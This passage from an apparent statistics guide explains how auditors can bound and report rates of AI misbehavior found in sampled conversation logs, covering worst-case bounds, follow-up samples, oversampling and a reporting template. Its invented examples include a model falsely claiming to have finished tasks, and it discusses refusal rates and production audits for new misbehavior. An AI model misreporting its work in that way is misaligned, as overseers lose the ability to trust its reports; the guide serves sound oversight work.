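An outsider can combine these sources, for example by taking the paid share of users from a survey and estimating paid users' relative activity from a browsing panel. The result will be rough, so the auditor should repeat the calculation with other plausible shares. In the tier example, a paid share of 40 to 60 percent gives a weighted rate of 3.6 to 4.4 percent, well above the raw 2.8 percent.

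## Bounds, follow-up samples and reporting

Weighting assumes that the sampled conversations in each group resemble the missing ones. An auditor who can't defend that assumption can instead calculate the lowest and highest overall rates that fit the data, by supposing first that none of the missing conversations show the behavior and then that all of them do.

### Worst-case bounds

Let W again be the missing share and p_in the rate among the conversations in the data. The rate among the missing ones can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so

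(1 − W) × p_in ≤ true rate ≤ (1 − W) × p_in + W

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that the width of this range equals the missing share. A larger sample doesn't narrow it, because the same share of the added cases is missing.

In *Values in the Wild*, the filter kept 44.0 percent of the 700,000 sampled conversations, and Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0 percent of those. The rate across all sampled conversations is therefore between 1.3 percent (0.44 × 3.0), if Claude never strongly resisted in the removed conversations, and 57.3 percent (1.3 + 56.0), if it always did.

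The range is even wider for a claim about all of Claude's traffic. If Free and Pro conversations were 60 percent of that traffic (an invented figure), the limits would be 0.8 and 74.4 percent.

Ranges like these are usually criticized as useless. In 1954, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious approach for surveys with missing answers, but Cochran later decided that its error limits were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also calls worst-case bounds often uninteresting in practice. Manski replies that researchers can get a precise estimate from the same data only by adding assumptions, which they often can't support. Nobody thinks that Claude resisted users in every removed conversation, but that judgment is based on general knowledge about factual questions, not on the study's labels, so it is an assumption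 that an auditor should state and test.

An auditor can also avoid reporting a range by limiting the claim to subjective conversations. This is legitimate, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how often Claude refuses people. Manski criticizes researchers who swap a useful question for one they can answer exactly, and quotes Tukey's preference for "an approximate answer to the right question".

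### Adding assumptions one at a time

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but are harder to believe, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) therefore recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range. For strong resistance, the results are:

| Assumed rate in the removed conversations | Rate in all 700,000 |
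|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 1.3% to 57.3% |
| At most 10% | 1.3% to 6.9% |
| At most twice the kept rate | 1.3% to 4.7% |
| No higher than the kept rate | 1.3% to 3.0% |
| Equal to the kept rate | 3.0% |

The fourth assumption seems reasonable, since factual questions rarely involve conflicting values. However, the label for strong resistance also covers refusals, and the filter may have removed some refused requests because they had factual answers. Huang and colleagues' prompt includes any conversation in which the AI "declines to answer at any point". A grader that applied this literally might even count replies in which the model can't open a link or look up today's weather.

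The assumption fails only if more than about 11,750 of the 391,790 removed conversations qualify as strong resistance, compared with roughly 9,200 of the kept ones. The 0.7 percent rate in software development suggests that technical requests seldom lead to refusals, but that rate comes mainly from design discussions, which the filter kept. The grader could also choose "no values" for purely technical exchanges, and it may have given that label to some refused factual questions. The assumption is probably right, but the published figures can't confirm it.

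A weak assumption can be enough to show which of two models has the higher rate. With no assumption, the rate of strong resistance is between 5.9 and 43.8 percent for Claude 3 Opus and between 0.9 and 57.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so either model could have the higher rate. If strong resistance was no more common in each model's removed conversations than in its kept ones, the ranges narrow to 5.9 to 9.5 percent for Opus and 0.9 to 2.1 percent for Sonnet, so Opus has the higher rate.

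Auditors can sometimes design a study to make an assumption believable. Suppose a company randomly shows each user one of two requests for permission to study their conversations. The first yields 60 percent of conversations, with a misbehavior rate of 5 percent, and the second yields 90 percent, with a rate of 4 percent. The worst-case ranges for the true rate are 3.0 to 43.0 percent and 3.6 to 13.6 percent. Because the company assigned the requests at random, the true rate should be the same in both groups apart from chance, so it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 3.6 and 13.6 percent. Manski calls such overlaps intersection bounds. Showing a more persuasive request to a small random group can therefore narrow the range for all users, as long as the wording doesn't change how people use the model.

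### Following up on the removed conversations

A random sample of the removed conversations can replace these assumptions with data. Suppose an auditor grades 3,000 of them and finds no strong resistance. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding no case in n conversations would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the rule of three:

upper 95 percent limit ≈ 3 / n

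Here the limit is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1 percent, so the overall rate can be no higher than 1.32 + 0.56 × 0.1, or about 1.4 percent. The follow-up would use about 1 percent as many labels as the original study and would shrink the range from 56 points to less than a tenth of a point.

The auditor may also find some cases:

| Cases in 3,000 removed conversations | Rate among the removed | Rate in all 700,000 |
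|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.1% | 1.3% to 1.4% |
| 15 | 0.3% to 0.8% | 1.5% to 1.8% |
| 90 | 2.4% to 3.7% | 2.7% to 3.4% |

The rule is common in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and says that drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 conversations are in Portuguese, the limit for Portuguese conversations is 2 percent.

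*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. A grader that catches 80 percent of cases raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.125 percent. Privacy rules can have a much larger effect. If categories with fewer than 50 conversations are left out, a missing category could contain up to 49 of the 3,000 conversations, or 1.6 percent.

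Follow-up samples are easier to complete with logs than with surveys. *A note on the optimum allocation of resources* (2023) points out that drawing a random sample of people who didn't respond works only if everyone in that sample responds, which is hard to achieve. The conversations that a filter removes are usually still on the company's servers, so the auditor can draw a random sample of them and grade every one. The same isn't true of conversations that users deleted or refused to share.

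### Dividing the labels between kept and removed conversations

This kind of follow-up is a form of two-phase sampling, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1938, according to *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020). The researcher first records information that is easy to collect for every case, such as the filter's decision, and uses it to sort the cases into groups. The second phase collects information that takes more work, such as a person's judgment, for a random sample from each group. To estimate the overall rate, the researcher multiplies each group's share of all cases by its rate in the second-phase sample and adds the results.

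If the auditor trusts the grader, the 308,210 existing labels already measure the kept group precisely, and all new labels should go to the removed group. If people need to check conversations in both groups, Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing a sample applies, with √(p(1 − p)) as the standard deviation of a group with rate p. The auditor doesn't know the rate among the removed conversations and has to guess it. With 5,000 human labels and a rate of 3 percent among the kept conversations, the best division is:

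| Guessed rate among the removed | Labels for kept | Labels for removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,050 | 950 |
| 0.5% | 3,280 | 1,720 |
| 3.0% | 2,200 | 2,800 |

In the last row, the division is proportional to the groups' sizes. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) proves more generally that sampling in proportion to size is best only when outcomes vary equally within every group.

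A wrong guess can widen the margin of error. If the auditor plans for 0.1 percent and the real rate is 3 percent, the overall margin is ±0.65 points, compared with ±0.47 under the best division. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025) addresses this by splitting the second phase into waves and using the early labels to plan the later waves. For example, the auditor could start with 500 labels from each group. If these contain 15 cases among the kept conversations and 2 among the removed, the best total division is about 3,400 kept and 1,600 removed, so the second wave would take 2,900 more kept conversations and 1,100 more removed ones.

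If the first wave finds no cases among the removed conversations, putting a rate of zero into the formula would end the follow-up after 500 labels. Planning with the rule-of-three limit, which is 0.6 percent for 500 conversations, is safer.

### How different would enterprise users have to be?

The auditor often can't sample the missing group. In that case, the auditor can use sensitivity analysis to work out how different that group would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

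In this invented example, a company finds that its model falsely claims to have finished a task in 0.4 percent of consumer conversations. It wants to announce that the rate for all users is below 1 percent, but 30 percent of conversations come from enterprise customers, whose logs it can't study. The claim fails if the enterprise rate is above

tipping point = (limit − (1 − W) × p_in) / W

which is (1 − 0.7 × 0.4) / 0.3, or 2.4 percent. The enterprise rate would have to be six times the consumer rate. The answer depends heavily on the size of the missing group:

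| Enterprise share of conversations | Tipping point | Multiple of the consumer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.4% | 31 |
| 30% | 2.4% | 6 |
| 60% | 1.4% | 3.5 |

Differences between measured groups can help the auditor judge whether a sixfold gap is plausible. In the running example, strong resistance was 13 times as common in creative writing as in software development, so different kinds of work can produce gaps this large. False claims of finished work could easily be more common in long enterprise tasks that nobody checks step by step. The company therefore shouldn't make its claim without more evidence if the share is 30 percent, though the claim would be fairly safe at 5 percent.

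A different method suits samples that include every group but may have the wrong weights. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, consider the bias from leaving a variable out of the weights:

bias = ρ × √(variance of the behavior × variance of the weights × R² / (1 − R²))

The error in the weights is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones. R² is the variance of this error divided by the variance of the ideal weights, and ρ is the correlation between the error and the behavior. The auditor can calculate the two variances from the sample but has to consider a range of values for R² and ρ.

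In the earlier example with 8,000 free and 2,000 paid conversations, weighting by tier gave a misbehavior rate of 4.0 percent. If R² is 0.2, the true rate would reach 5 percent only if ρ were about −0.16. Hartman and Huang recommend comparing such figures with those for variables the researcher did measure. Leaving out the tier would have given a ρ of about −0.10, so the missing variable would have to be more closely related to misbehavior than the tier is. Their method assumes that everyone in the population has some chance of being in the sample, so it can't be used for enterprise customers whose logs are off limits.

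### How many conversations it takes to see a rare harm

Inverting the rule of three gives the sample size needed to find a rare harm. A sample needs about 3 / p conversations to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a harm with rate p. One case is easy to overlook, so an auditor may want at least ten, which requires about 15.7 / p conversations for the same 95 percent chance.

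| Rate of the harm | Sample for at least one case | Sample for at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.57 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 157 million |

Williams and colleagues also required ten cases in their search for new kinds of misbehavior, but they wanted more than a 95 percent chance of finding them. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, which left 0.5 percent for each kind. As a result, their sample of about 700,000 could rule out only behaviors with a rate of at least 2.86 per 100,000. A sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case of a behavior nearly seven times as rare.

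### Oversampling risky conversations

For very rare harms, it is often cheaper to sample risky conversations more heavily and then weight them back. The image-sharing company Pinterest does this with posts to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for more than a year. A post's chance of selection is proportional to

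views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even posts with the lowest scores some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and the calculation divides by each post's chance of selection. The risk score affects which posts the model labels but not how it labels them. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels.

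An inaccurate risk score mostly reduces precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate in a simulation, the intervals became 63 percent wider, but the estimates were still right on average. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. Squaring the scores narrowed the intervals by about a further 15 percent, but raising them to the fourth power made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores.

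An invented example with conversations shows why. Out of 1 million conversations, a classifier marks 10,000 as high-risk, and 200 of those contain a harm. The other 990,000 contain 50 cases that the classifier missed, so the true rate is 25 per 100,000. The auditor can label 10,000 conversations:

| Sample | High-risk | Others | Expected cases | 95 percent margin per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
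| Random | 100 | 9,900 | 2.5 | ±31 |
| Some oversampling | 2,000 | 8,000 | 40 | ±17 |
| Heavy oversampling | 9,000 | 1,000 | 180 | ±44 |

In the second row, each high-risk conversation has a weight of 5 and each ordinary conversation has a weight of about 124. Heavy oversampling finds the most cases but gives the worst estimate, because each of the 1,000 sampled ordinary conversations represents 990.

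The third design can also look much more precise than it is. There is a 95 percent chance that the 1,000 ordinary conversations contain no cases. The estimate would then be about 20 per 100,000, and the usual formula would give a margin of ±3 or less, which excludes the true rate of 25. By the rule of three, finding no cases in that sample shows only that the rate among ordinary conversations is below about 300 per 100,000. An auditor should report that limit as well as the estimate.

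Auditors can also oversample a model's replies, since a model may answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and harmfully once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, then samples replies from that version. It weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted share of harmful replies estimates how often the original model would reply harmfully. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it suits developers and people studying open models.

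### Harms that occur only in excluded products

Increasing the sample size or reweighting the sample cannot reveal a harm that occurs only in a product outside the sampling frame. Suppose a model sometimes pays the wrong supplier, but only in accounting software that calls it through the API. A sample of consumer chats will contain no such cases, whether it has 700,000 conversations or 700 million. Weighting cannot correct for this because a conversation's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, which is zero for an API conversation, so the weight is undefined.

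The rule of three still gives a limit in this case, but only for consumer chats. If API traffic makes up 20 percent of all conversations, the worst-case range for the overall rate is 0 to 20 percent, even if the auditor has read every consumer chat. To narrow that range, the auditor needs some API conversations or a direct test of the accounting software.

New features create a similar gap in forecasts from older conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, but caution that even this may miss harms from abilities the earlier model didn't have.

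### A reporting template

Readers can judge a result for themselves if the auditor reports what went into it. This template covers the main points, with *Values in the Wild* as an example:

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Event, unit, denominator and population | Share of subjective conversations with strong resistance |
| Window | Dates, and the period the claim covers | February 18–25, 2025, for both |
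| Tiers and products | Those included and left out, with shares of traffic | Claude.ai Free and Pro; business plans and API left out |
| Model versions | Share of the sample for each | 91.0% Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Filter errors | Sensitivity, specificity and number checked | 97.8% agreement in 90 conversations |
| Grader errors | The same, for each model compared | 90.0% agreement in 80 conversations |
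| Weights | Method, source of population shares, effective sample size | None |
| Bounds | Range with no assumption, then with each added one | 1.3% to 57.3%; 1.3% to 3.0% if the removed rate is no higher |
| Suppressed results | Minimum sizes and share of conversations affected | Features found in only one or a few conversations removed |

The report should also include a flow chart that shows how many conversations each step removed:

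```
All Claude conversations, February 18–25, 2025   (number not given)
        |
        |  left out: business plans, API         (number not given)
        v
Claude.ai Free and Pro conversations             (number not given)
        |
        |  random sample
        v
700,000 sampled conversations
        |
        |  removed by the filter: 391,790
        v
308,210 graded conversations
        |
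        v
About 9,200 with strong resistance (3.0%)
```

The missing numbers at the top are the ones a reader would need to work out how much of Claude's traffic the study covers.

Auditors should keep more detailed records for themselves. Pinterest's system saves the sampled items and their weights, the labels, and the versions of the prompt, policy and model for every run. When an estimate jumps, staff can check whether a few heavily weighted items caused it. Sen and colleagues say that documenting a study's limitations lets people compare it with other studies.

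### Two published claims, rewritten

In their public summary, Huang and colleagues write: "Sometimes Claude strongly resists the user's values (3.0% of conversations)." The summary explains the filter a few paragraphs earlier, but a reader who sees only this sentence would take 3.0 percent as a share of all conversations. A version that fits the sample is:

In a random sample of Claude.ai Free and Pro conversations from February 18 to 25, 2025, an AI grader found that Claude strongly resisted the user's values or refused a request in 3.0 percent of the conversations that a filter rated subjective. The rate across the whole sample was at least 1.3 percent, but the rate among the conversations the filter removed is unknown.

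Williams and colleagues report that for GPT-5.4, "the audit of production conversations surfaced no novel misbehavior type". This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model has no new kinds of misbehavior. A more complete version is:

An automated audit of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of misbehavior. If the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds, the result rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any new kind that occurs at a rate of 2.86 or more per 100,000 replies. The sample excluded Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, Temporary Chats, employees, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

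Both versions are too long for a headline. "Claude strongly resisted users in 3 percent of subjective chats in one week of 2025" and "Audit of 700,000 ChatGPT conversations finds no new kind of misbehavior" are short enough, and neither makes a claim about conversations that nobody examined.
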